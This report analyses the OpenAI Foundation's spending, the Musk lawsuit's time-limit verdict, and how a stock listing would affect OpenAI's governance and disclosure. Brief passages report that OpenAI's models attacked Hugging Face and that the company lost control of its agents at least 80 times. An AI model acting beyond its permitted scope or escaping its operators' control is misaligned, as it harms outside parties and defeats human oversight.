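The Foundation's giving sped up in 2026. In March it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com). Its commitments were ahead of schedule and far larger than anything the nonprofit had made before.

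The Foundation's spending is still slow compared with its $25 billion pledge. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfill, and the Foundation has paid out less than 4% of it so far. Not for Private Gain noted that a private foundation, a charity usually funded from one donor's fortune, has to spend about 5% of its assets a year. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but with assets of $200 billion, it would require spending $10 billion a year.

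The Foundation has good reasons to give its money away slowly. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and a new organisation would probably waste a lot of the money if it tried to give away $10 billion in its first year. It also has to turn shares in an unlisted company into cash. Either reason would be enough for most charities, but OpenAI defended the exchange by saying that the nonprofit would have the money before AGI arrives. If Altman is right to expect AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026, nearly all the $25 billion will be spent after that, and the Foundation will have given up its claim on the extreme gains without making much use of the early money.

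### Who runs the programmes

The OpenAI Foundation now lists three programmes, on life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health and science research, runs the life sciences programme, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs AI resilience. In September 2026 the foundation announced work on public health data, AI forecasting for small farmers and voice technology. Not for Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, thought the grantmaking areas fitted the mission and called the early hires promising.

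The Foundation still had no chief executive in September, and Not for Private Gain wants one who is independent of the company. Independence matters for grants as well as oversight, because the Foundation's spending can easily help OpenAI's business. The group's examples were retraining schemes that teach people to use ChatGPT, and a reluctance to fund research that might expose risks in OpenAI's models. Zaremba helped build OpenAI, and his programme will have to deal with the second problem, since such research could embarrass the company.

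The OpenAI Foundation's governance alarmed nonprofit leaders more than its size did, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

A Foundation grant can serve the mission and also save OpenAI Group money. In June the Foundation made a grant as a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, which plausibly serves the mission. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, but they appear to have used company money. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have done the same, the grant saved its shareholders some money, and about three quarters of that saving goes to shareholders other than the Foundation.

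## Musk's lawsuit and what the verdict decided

Much of what is publicly known about the profit caps came out because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Musk co-founded the nonprofit and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning the charity he had funded into a business that enriched them, and he asked a federal court in Oakland to remove Altman and undo the for-profit conversion. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed the claims the jury had heard, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

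### The claims and how they shrank

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August 2024. He added Microsoft as a defendant that November. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case in two and expedited the claims about the charity because of their public importance. Three of Musk's original 26 claims went to the jury.

| Claim | Against | Outcome |
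|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the Foundation | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly gained at someone's expense) | The same three and OpenAI Group | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | Failed along with the first claim |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | The nonprofit and other OpenAI defendants | Musk dropped both just before trial |
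| Three claims on the nonprofit's behalf | OpenAI defendants | The judge dismissed them because Musk had no right to sue for the nonprofit |
| Mainly competition claims | OpenAI, Microsoft and others | Left for a second phase |

Musk said he dropped the fraud claims to "streamline the case", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). The choice was odd because his best documents were about whether his co-founders had been honest with him, and the judge had already ruled that a jury could hear the fraud claims. But fraud has a three-year time limit too, so keeping those claims would probably not have saved the case.

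### What Musk asked the court to do

In January 2026, Musk sought a single remedy, more than $100 billion in wrongful gains, and until three weeks before the trial he wanted that money paid to him. His expert, Paul Wazzan, calculated the amount by multiplying the company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the part of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's donations. OpenAI's lawyers asked Wazzan how much of this gain was the nonprofit's, and he answered, "All of it," according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026) that April. The lawsuit was meant to rescue the nonprofit, but this remedy would have taken most of what it owned.

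On 7 April Musk changed his demands. He now wanted the court to:

- return the gains, including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers
- hold OpenAI to its original commitments, with the judge supervising future product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions
- unwind the October 2025 recapitalization

Musk also promised not to seek any award for himself, his AI company xAI or any fund he controls, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026).

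OpenAI called this a "legal ambush". It pointed out that the judge had already barred Musk from suing on the nonprofit's behalf, and that one of his lawyers had told her weeks earlier that he would mention the recapitalization only as a past event. Musk's own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but the earlier restructurings. The new demands fitted Musk's argument much better than the old one did, but he probably wasn't entitled to all of them. The verdict came before the judge had to rule on any remedy.

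### When a gift creates a charitable trust

A nonprofit can usually spend a donation on any part of its mission. But if the donor gives the money for a specific purpose, the gift may create a charitable trust, and the nonprofit must use the money for that purpose. Under California law, a charitable trust requires a donor who shows an intention to create it, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. To win, Musk had to prove that his gifts had created a trust and that OpenAI had broken its terms.

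Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general use does not, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for general use. Musk said he had attached the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit.

In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. By January 2026 she thought there was enough evidence for a trial. In her ruling, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she rejected the argument that a donor must add conditions beyond what the charity already does. For example, a gift for medical research can create a trust even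 at a hospital that exists partly to do research.

That helped Musk, since almost any gift to OpenAI in 2016 was a gift for AI research. But his two conditions were still hard to prove. In its 2015 certificate, the nonprofit promised open source only "when applicable", and it stayed a nonprofit even after moving its work into a company. Musk had to convince the jury that he and his co-founders had understood the conditions to require more than that.

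OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any right to complain because he had donated through intermediaries. Most of these were donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money once the donor has paid it in and taken a tax deduction. The judge disagreed, because accepting that argument would make many charitable gifts very hard to enforce.

### Musk's evidence

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, kept telling the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

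Musk relied most on documents from 2017, by which time the founders had realised that donations would not pay for AGI. That September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" and paying for their startup. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, a board member who worked for Musk.

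In private notes that November, however, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without Musk. Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

These notes are bad for Brockman because they show that he privately wanted a for-profit while Musk was hearing that OpenAI would stay as it was. But they prove less than Musk's side suggested. The "morally bankrupt" line is about cutting Musk out, not about having a for-profit company. And 16 months later OpenAI set up an arm that the nonprofit controlled, which is not quite what Brockman had been describing.

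According to the judge's January order, after Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, into the for-profit arm. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this or about the details of the profit cap. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered in 2018 whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

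In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft, and one of its aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The stated reason was "private benefit risk", presumably the risk of breaking the tax rules against using a charity to enrich insiders. The plan matters well beyond Musk's complaint because it shows that OpenAI was considering ending nonprofit control almost three years before publicly proposing it, and before both the release of ChatGPT and the firing of Altman. Investors' alarm at the firing may have made an existing idea more urgent.

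Musk argued that the breach was Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023, which gave Microsoft a bigger share of the profits and more rights to OpenAI's technology. His lawyers also pointed to the stakes insiders had received, including Brockman's, worth about $30 billion, and to contracts with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested. They spent hours on former directors' testimony about the events of November 2023 to persuade the jury not to believe Altman.

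### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's first defense was that nobody had made Musk a binding promise. In 2025, the judge had asked why he gave tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer replied that the relationship was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

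That went too far, because the 2017 emails do show that Musk wanted a nonprofit and that his co-founders told him he would have one. But he had given most of the money by then, so the emails are weak evidence that his earlier gifts came with conditions.

OpenAI's second answer was that Musk had been happy with a for-profit as long as he ran it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, and that when they refused he stopped funding OpenAI and tried to fold it into Tesla. He had proposed in writing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". During the same talks, Musk also insisted that OpenAI stay a "philanthropic endeavor". But according to the Daily Journal's account of his testimony, he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of the equity. That complaint about his share undercuts his objection on principle to people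 profiting from a charity.

Third, OpenAI said that Musk was suing as a competitor. He started xAI in 2023, sued in 2024 and tried to buy the nonprofit's assets in 2025. This gave the jury a reason to doubt him, but his motive for suing doesn't bear on whether OpenAI broke a trust.

OpenAI's lawyers added that nobody had robbed the Foundation, since it is now worth about $200 billion. That is a good answer to the charge that the charity is poorer, but Musk's main charge was that OpenAI had used his gifts for the wrong purpose, which a charity can do even as it grows richer.

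### Why the case ended on time limits

Lawsuits have deadlines, partly because memories fade and people make plans assuming that old deals will stand. Musk had three years to sue for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, starting when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Because he sued on 5 August 2024, the trust claim was too late if that point came before 5 August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if it came before 5 August 2022. For Microsoft, which he sued later, the cutoff was 14 November 2021.

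The defendants could show that Musk had known a good deal before any of these dates:

- **2017:** By his own testimony, he started to suspect that he was being "swindled". He stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million.
- **August 2018:** Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm. He did not reply.
- **March 2019:** Altman sent him a draft of the announcement. Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new arm.
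- **July 2019:** Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment.
- **September 2020:** Musk posted that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment, for office rent, the same month.

Musk replied that he had realised the truth slowly, through three phases of growing suspicion, the last of which began around 2022 (The Ringer, 2026). He testified that a company with capped profits hadn't violated the nonprofit's goal, and that Altman had reassured him by text after the 2020 post (Subburam, 2026, *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*). Altman had also told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". On this account, Musk realised he had a claim only with the 2023 deal.

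The judge had twice declined to settle this dispute without a jury. OpenAI's lawyers had to argue that the events of 2017 to 2020 should have alarmed Musk, while insisting that there was nothing alarming about them. This was slightly awkward but not contradictory, since a defendant can say both that it did nothing wrong and that anyone who thought otherwise should have sued years ago.

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. The verdict form began with the time limits, and Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that once the jurors found both main claims too late, they were instructed to skip everything else. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once, saying, "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026).

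Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, reported that the jury found Musk knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 2021. The verdict form was less specific. Jurors only had to answer whether each claim was too late, and under their instructions it was enough that Musk should have known about the conduct. They didn't have to name the event that should have alerted him. The 2020 post is an obvious candidate, because Musk described OpenAI as captured in it, which makes it hard to claim that he suspected nothing.

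### What the verdict left open

Both sides read more into the verdict than the jury decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it reflected the fact that OpenAI is "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". Musk posted that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was "WHEN they did it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The jury didn't decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, or whether Altman and Brockman had misled him. It also didn't reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct, such as his attempts to hire its staff for a rival, should count against him.

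Savitt's claim that the decision was "not a technical decision" was better supported. The jurors had heard Musk explain when he learned of the events at issue, and they didn't accept that his explanation made the lawsuit timely. But that finding is about Musk and doesn't support OpenAI's position on the mission.

The trial tested the October 2025 recapitalization even less. The deal happened more than a year after Musk sued, and his lawyers barely raised it before April 2026. A deadline that passed in 2021 also can't apply to a deal made in 2025. Someone else could still ask a court whether the recapitalization honoured the mission, if the law allows them to sue.

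### Who else could go to court

Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. Then, in the *Holt* case, the state's highest court let a charity's trustees sue too, partly because attorneys general can't watch every charity. In 2005 a California court also let a donor sue. The donor, a foundation, had paid for a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the university had failed to fill the post as agreed. Gonzalez Rogers relied on both cases when she ruled that Musk could sue as a donor. The verdict leaves that ruling in place, though other courts don't have to follow it.

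OpenAI's other early donors could try the same argument. They would have to show that they gave for a specific purpose, and if they sued over events in 2019 or 2023, they would face the same deadlines as Musk.

The attorneys general have much more freedom to sue. California's attorney general, Bonta, has ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust and doesn't need to have given OpenAI anything. He declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 and negotiated instead. He promised not to object to the recapitalization, so he would now need a good reason to challenge it. He could more easily sue over something the Foundation's directors did afterwards. His November 2026 lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face doesn't raise the question of the charity's purpose, because he brought it under laws that apply to any business.

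A director of the Foundation could probably sue as well. OpenAI argued that Musk couldn't ask for Altman's removal, citing a California law that reserves such requests for directors, a minimum number of members and the attorney general. Musk left the board in 2018. Its current directors include Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. A director would have to be very unhappy to take colleagues to court, and none has publicly threatened to.

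Most other people and groups, including ChatGPT's users and the nonprofits in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, cannot challenge the restructuring in court. Twelve former employees who thought OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots could only file a brief supporting Musk. Now that his claims have been dismissed, the people best placed to ask a court whether the restructuring served the mission are two attorneys general who agreed not to oppose it and a board most of whose members approved it.

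### The appeal and the road to a listing

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party normally has to wait until the whole case is over to appeal, and claims remained for the second phase. Molo therefore planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal sooner, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that she had granted it or that the appeals court had ruled on anything.

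Musk's appeal looks difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge suggested that he would struggle on appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. He would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, for example in what she told the jurors about when the time limit for suing starts to run. Even then, he would probably win only a new trial, where he would still have to prove that a trust existed.

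Musk's companies have another case against OpenAI, which goes to trial in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027. They accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market, according to 凤凰网. Apple settled in September. The case could cost OpenAI money, but it doesn't concern the charity.

Three days after the Oakland verdict, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that OpenAI "remains on track" for one of the largest stock market listings in history. OpenAI's banks must have started on the draft prospectus before the verdict, so they evidently hadn't treated the lawsuit as a reason to wait. Even so, the lawsuit would have been a serious problem for anyone trying to sell the shares.

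Musk's demands could have disrupted OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Unwinding the recapitalization would have reversed the exchange that gave investors ordinary stock. Removing Altman would have meant listing without the chief executive whose dismissal nearly caused the company to collapse in 2023. If the judge had agreed to supervise future fundraising, OpenAI might have needed her approval for the listing. The verdict made all of this unlikely, at least for as long as an appeal takes. It did not limit what the attorneys general could ask a court to do.

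## What a stock market listing would change

The jury's verdict of 18 May 2026 removed one obstacle to a listing, and three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Six months later, it still hasn't listed. If it does, the Foundation will probably keep its main legal powers over the company, but how it uses them will affect the share price. Some of the rules for listed companies would also help people who want to hold OpenAI to its mission.

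### How September 2026 became 2027

OpenAI announced the filing on 8 June because it expected the news to leak, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). It warned that a listing "may be a while". Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* noted reports that OpenAI had missed internal revenue targets and that Altman and finance chief Sarah Friar disagreed about the timing.

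By late June the press was reporting a possible delay to 2027. Bloomberg attributed it to volatile technology stocks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). A few days later Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, relayed a report that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

On 11 September Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that "everything happening with safety" made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out a listing in 2026. Estrada (2026) called this the first on-the-record confirmation in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI think it could kill everyone.

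In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about future catastrophes than present problems. Her suspicion is reasonable. OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, before its models attacked Hugging Face, so safety was probably not the original reason. Anthropic faced the same public fears and still listed in November. But OpenAI had more to explain, since a prospectus published in September would have had to describe the attack while California was still investigating it.

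*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, but didn't name a source. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) uses the safer wording "sometime in 2027".

### OpenAI's finances in December 2026

In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue for September was $20 billion below the $70 billion it had indicated earlier, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). At the end of November, annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, a fifth below OpenAI's plan.

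These figures are partly forecasts. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) explains that OpenAI combines its subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Forlini reported that the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, at least partly caused the shortfall. OpenAI replied that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly".

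Private investors have become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and sources described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A week later it cut the amount it sought to $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It had secured about $11 billion by then (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026). In early December it was still struggling to raise the rest.

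Employees have already been able to sell some shares. In August OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Companies usually bring in outside investors to buy the shares in these sales, but OpenAI used its own money. It spent more than a third of the amount it was soon struggling to raise.

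Forlini reported that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the money would last almost three years. Altman's claim that OpenAI felt no pressure to list is therefore believable for now, though its spending plans are much larger than its cash.

### Why OpenAI wants public money

In April, Friar gave the main reason to list when she told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets". By Landymore's account, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November listing, about four times what OpenAI is seeking privately, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares were trading 45% above their listing price in early December, so the legal form doesn't seem to deter buyers.

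OpenAI also has a more specific incentive to list. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 round, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If that condition still applies, a listing would release the $35 billion.

Friar also said becoming a public company is a "credentializing moment", because outsiders check the balance sheet and the SEC oversees the company. Business customers choosing between OpenAI and a listed competitor may care about that scrutiny.

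OpenAI didn't specify in June what would be easier to do as a private company. Large losses and sudden changes of plan are obvious candidates. Since then, OpenAI has paused some of its training twice for safety reasons, and Altman has linked the delay to safety work. A listed company can also pause training, but it has to explain the cost to shareholders. If OpenAI finds safety work easier while it is private, that is a good reason to stay private longer, and the Foundation's directors should consider it.

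### What happens to the Foundation's votes

The Foundation's stake has probably fallen to about 22% already. If OpenAI sold $20 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would barely change. If it then listed and sold a little over 5% in new shares, the same proportion Anthropic seems to have sold, the Foundation would have about 21%.

The Foundation would still appoint all the directors, but it would have a smaller share of the votes, making it easier for other shareholders to remove a director by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation opposed the removal, they would need about 84% of the other shares, down from about 90% in October 2025.

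That is still a lot, and it might be harder to get in a listed company because small investors often don't vote. If the rule requires two thirds of all shares, as such rules often do, every unvoted share counts in the director's favour. But a listing would also make it easier for Microsoft and other early investors to sell to funds that specialise in pressing for board changes. Those funds couldn't choose any replacements, though, so most would probably look for an easier target.

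A listing would also make the Foundation's shares much easier to sell. The Foundation could pay for its programmes by selling stock once any ban on sales by existing shareholders had ended. This would not weaken its control much, because it could sell every ordinary share it owns and still appoint the board. But if it sold them all, it would control a company in which it had no financial stake, and other shareholders might reasonably wonder how long that arrangement could last.

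### Whether Class N stock and the safety committee's contract would survive

Class N stock shouldn't convert into ordinary shares when OpenAI lists, although special shares often do, because OpenAI agreed in its memorandum with the California Attorney General that only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up. Banks or large investors could ask the board to give it up, perhaps in return for a better price, but they couldn't force the board to agree.

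The Safety and Security Committee's position is less certain, because its right to approve the company's safety decisions rests on an unpublished contract. In theory, that contract could have a clause that ends it when the company lists. The memorandum expressly forbids ending a separate contract for staff and services without the Foundation's written consent, but it doesn't give the committee's contract the same protection.

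That would be hard to reconcile with the committee's power to halt releases, which the memorandum also protects. So the power looks fairly safe, but a change to the contract could still narrow it or slow its use. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

### The approvals and notices a listing could trigger

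A listing isn't on the memorandum's list of decisions that need the Foundation's approval, nor on its list of changes that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Whether either requirement applies depends on the details:

| Step | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the public new shares that carry a vote on electing directors | Needed | Not needed |
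| Sell the public new shares without that vote | Not needed | Not needed |
| Change the governance guidelines to suit an exchange | Needed | Not needed |
| Rewrite the certificate in a way that materially weakens Class N stock | Needed | Needed |
| Give up Class N stock | The Foundation's own decision | Almost certainly needed, as a change of control |

Selling Class B shares to the public for cash doesn't appear to fit the exception for acquisitions, so a typical listing would probably need the Foundation's written approval at least once.

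California might get no formal notice of the listing. The attorney general would hardly be surprised by it, since his office meets OpenAI's executives every quarter, but he would have to get his information from the public prospectus or by asking questions at those meetings.

Not for Private Gain calls for the Foundation to publish any approval that a listing requires. Publication would be useful mainly for any reasons the Foundation gave. Nine of its eleven directors would first decide as company directors that listing was a good idea, then decide as Foundation directors whether it served the mission. They could reasonably argue that it did, because a listing would give the Foundation cash for its programmes and the company capital for its research. They would also need to explain why these benefits outweighed the new pressure on safety decisions.

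### Exchange rules for controlled companies

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and to leave decisions on executive pay and board nominations to those directors. Both exempt a "controlled company" from these rules, meaning one in which a single holder has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. OpenAI Group should qualify, since the Foundation alone appoints its board. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, whose members must all be independent.

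OpenAI has little use for the exemption because it has already made similar promises to California. But under those promises, its own board decides who is independent. The exchanges also have fixed tests, which OpenAI would have to apply if it didn't claim the exemption, and the result could depend on which exchange it chose.

Whether Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, counts as an independent director could depend on which exchange OpenAI chooses. He also runs Sierra, an AI startup that is a business partner of OpenAI. Suppose Sierra has revenue of $200 million a year and pays OpenAI $10 million for its models. Under the New York Stock Exchange's test, a director isn't independent if his employer's payments to or from the listed company exceed 2% of the employer's revenue or $1 million, whichever is more. Sierra's limit would be $4 million, so Taylor would fail. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of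 the revenue of whichever company receives the money. Here that is OpenAI, and 5% of its revenue is far more than $10 million, so Taylor would pass.

Two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run large financial companies that are also OpenAI customers. They would probably pass both tests, because companies that large are unlikely to spend 2% of their revenue on OpenAI's software. Not for Private Gain raises the concern that such relationships could affect their judgment, and passing the tests would not resolve it. Still, fixed tests would be better than a standard that nobody outside the company has seen.

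### Pressure from quarterly results

Listed companies in the United States usually report their results every three months, and investors compare those results with forecasts. OpenAI's results already affect other companies' share prices. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% on 4 December after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth about $275 billion. A similar 12% fall in OpenAI's own shares would reduce that by about $33 billion, more than the $25 billion the Foundation has pledged to spend.

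The public learned only through court testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice asked for models to be delayed. If OpenAI were listed, a two-month delay to a major model could make the company miss a revenue forecast, and executives would have to explain why to analysts. The committee would know this when deciding whether to ask for a delay, and its directors could still worry about the next results despite the mission-only rule.

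The pressure could be manageable. Shareholders can't take over the company or elect a new board while the Foundation holds Class N stock. Special voting shares have let the founders of Google and Meta spend heavily on projects that many investors disliked. The prospectus would have to warn buyers that a committee can halt the company's products for reasons unrelated to profit, which would make it harder for them to complain later that they hadn't been told. Before 2025, OpenAI's investors had to sign a much blunter warning.

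Employees may be a bigger source of pressure than shareholders. Altman's firing in November 2023 endangered a share sale that staff were counting on. After a listing they could sell at almost any time, so one board decision would be less likely to ruin their only chance. But they would see the value of their shares every day. Staff who had already sold would have less to lose from a cautious decision, while new employees paid in stock at a high price would have more. It's hard to say which group would matter more in a crisis.

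### Public disclosure and the right to sue

The prospectus could make public some of the documents that critics have been requesting for a year. SEC rules generally require a company to file its important contracts, with stricter rules for contracts with large shareholders named in the prospectus, as the Foundation would be. Both the committee's contract and the agreement on staff and services probably qualify, though OpenAI could black out commercially sensitive details. The written consent that sets out the committee's authority would probably stay private because it is an internal record of the nonprofit.

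OpenAI would also have to describe the business relationships its board considered when deciding that each director was independent. People who buy the shares can sue the company and its directors over serious errors in a prospectus, so both have a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

These rules exist to protect investors, so they are less useful for anything that matters to the public but not the share price. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack three business days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the rule would probably not have made the announcement any earlier. California says OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times, and most of those incidents might never have counted as material.

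The other gain is that a listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, section 367 of Delaware's corporation law would lower the stake they need from $25 billion to $2 million.

A charity could afford that. Public Citizen, or a few former employees who pooled their stock, could sue, claiming that OpenAI's directors had neglected the mission. They would normally need to have owned the shares when the directors made the decision, so they couldn't use the rule to challenge the 2025 restructuring. They would also have to overcome the wide discretion that Delaware law gives directors in balancing the mission against other interests.

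The mission-only rule might be easier to enforce. Section 367 covers lawsuits about balancing, but the company's certificate bars directors from balancing interests when they decide safety questions. A shareholder could therefore argue that the section's ownership threshold doesn't apply, and that someone with a single share can sue over a breach of the certificate. No court seems to have decided this for a clause like OpenAI's. A plaintiff would still need evidence of the directors' reasons, which a prospectus wouldn't provide.

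### Insiders' business dealings

OpenAI's dealings with companies its leaders have invested in are a good test of how much disclosure would achieve. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest, worth about $1.7 billion, is in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also own shares in Cerebras, the chipmaker with the $20 billion contract.

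The critics call this "a pattern of self-dealing", but the evidence they list shows conflicts of interest, which is a weaker charge. OpenAI needs chips and electricity, and buying them from a director's company can be a good deal if directors without a stake negotiated the contract and the price was fair. Altman's position is still awkward. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, he would gain personally if OpenAI overpaid one of these suppliers, and he would lose nothing as an OpenAI shareholder.

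These stakes matter for the mission as well as for investors' money. Someone who owns part of a chipmaker benefits when OpenAI buys more chips, and a long pause in training could mean buying fewer. This conflict would remain even if the price were fair.

The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation in May 2026, and ten state attorneys general wrote to the SEC asking it to examine Altman's dealings before a listing. The SEC is well placed to act on that letter because it can ask questions about the draft prospectus and require changes before the public sees it. Its questions and OpenAI's answers normally become public only after the review ends.

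OpenAI's best reply would be records showing that people with a stake took no part in these decisions. While OpenAI is private, it can withhold those records and its conflict-of-interest policy. A prospectus would have to describe how the company reviews and approves such deals. It would also have to list, with amounts, transactions above $120,000 from the past three financial years in which a director, senior executive or large shareholder had a material interest.

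A stake in the other company usually doesn't count, however, if OpenAI's insiders together own less than 10% of it and have no role there beyond a board seat. Altman's Helion stake would be under 10% only if Helion were worth more than $17 billion. The Cerebras stakes might well be small enough to leave out, even though the Cerebras contract is worth $20 billion. OpenAI could still disclose them voluntarily, and it would be unwise not to after the attorneys general's letter.

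Disclosure would make these deals easier to challenge, though it wouldn't ban any of them. Delaware law protects directors' balancing decisions only if the directors have no personal stake in them. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could argue that D'Angelo's Cerebras shares deprive him of that protection. OpenAI would probably answer that enough other directors had approved the contract. Under a 2025 change to Delaware law, courts also presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a deal he isn't a party to if the board has found him independent under the exchange's rules. The shareholder would need specific facts to overcome that presumption, and a large shareholding in the supplier might be enough.
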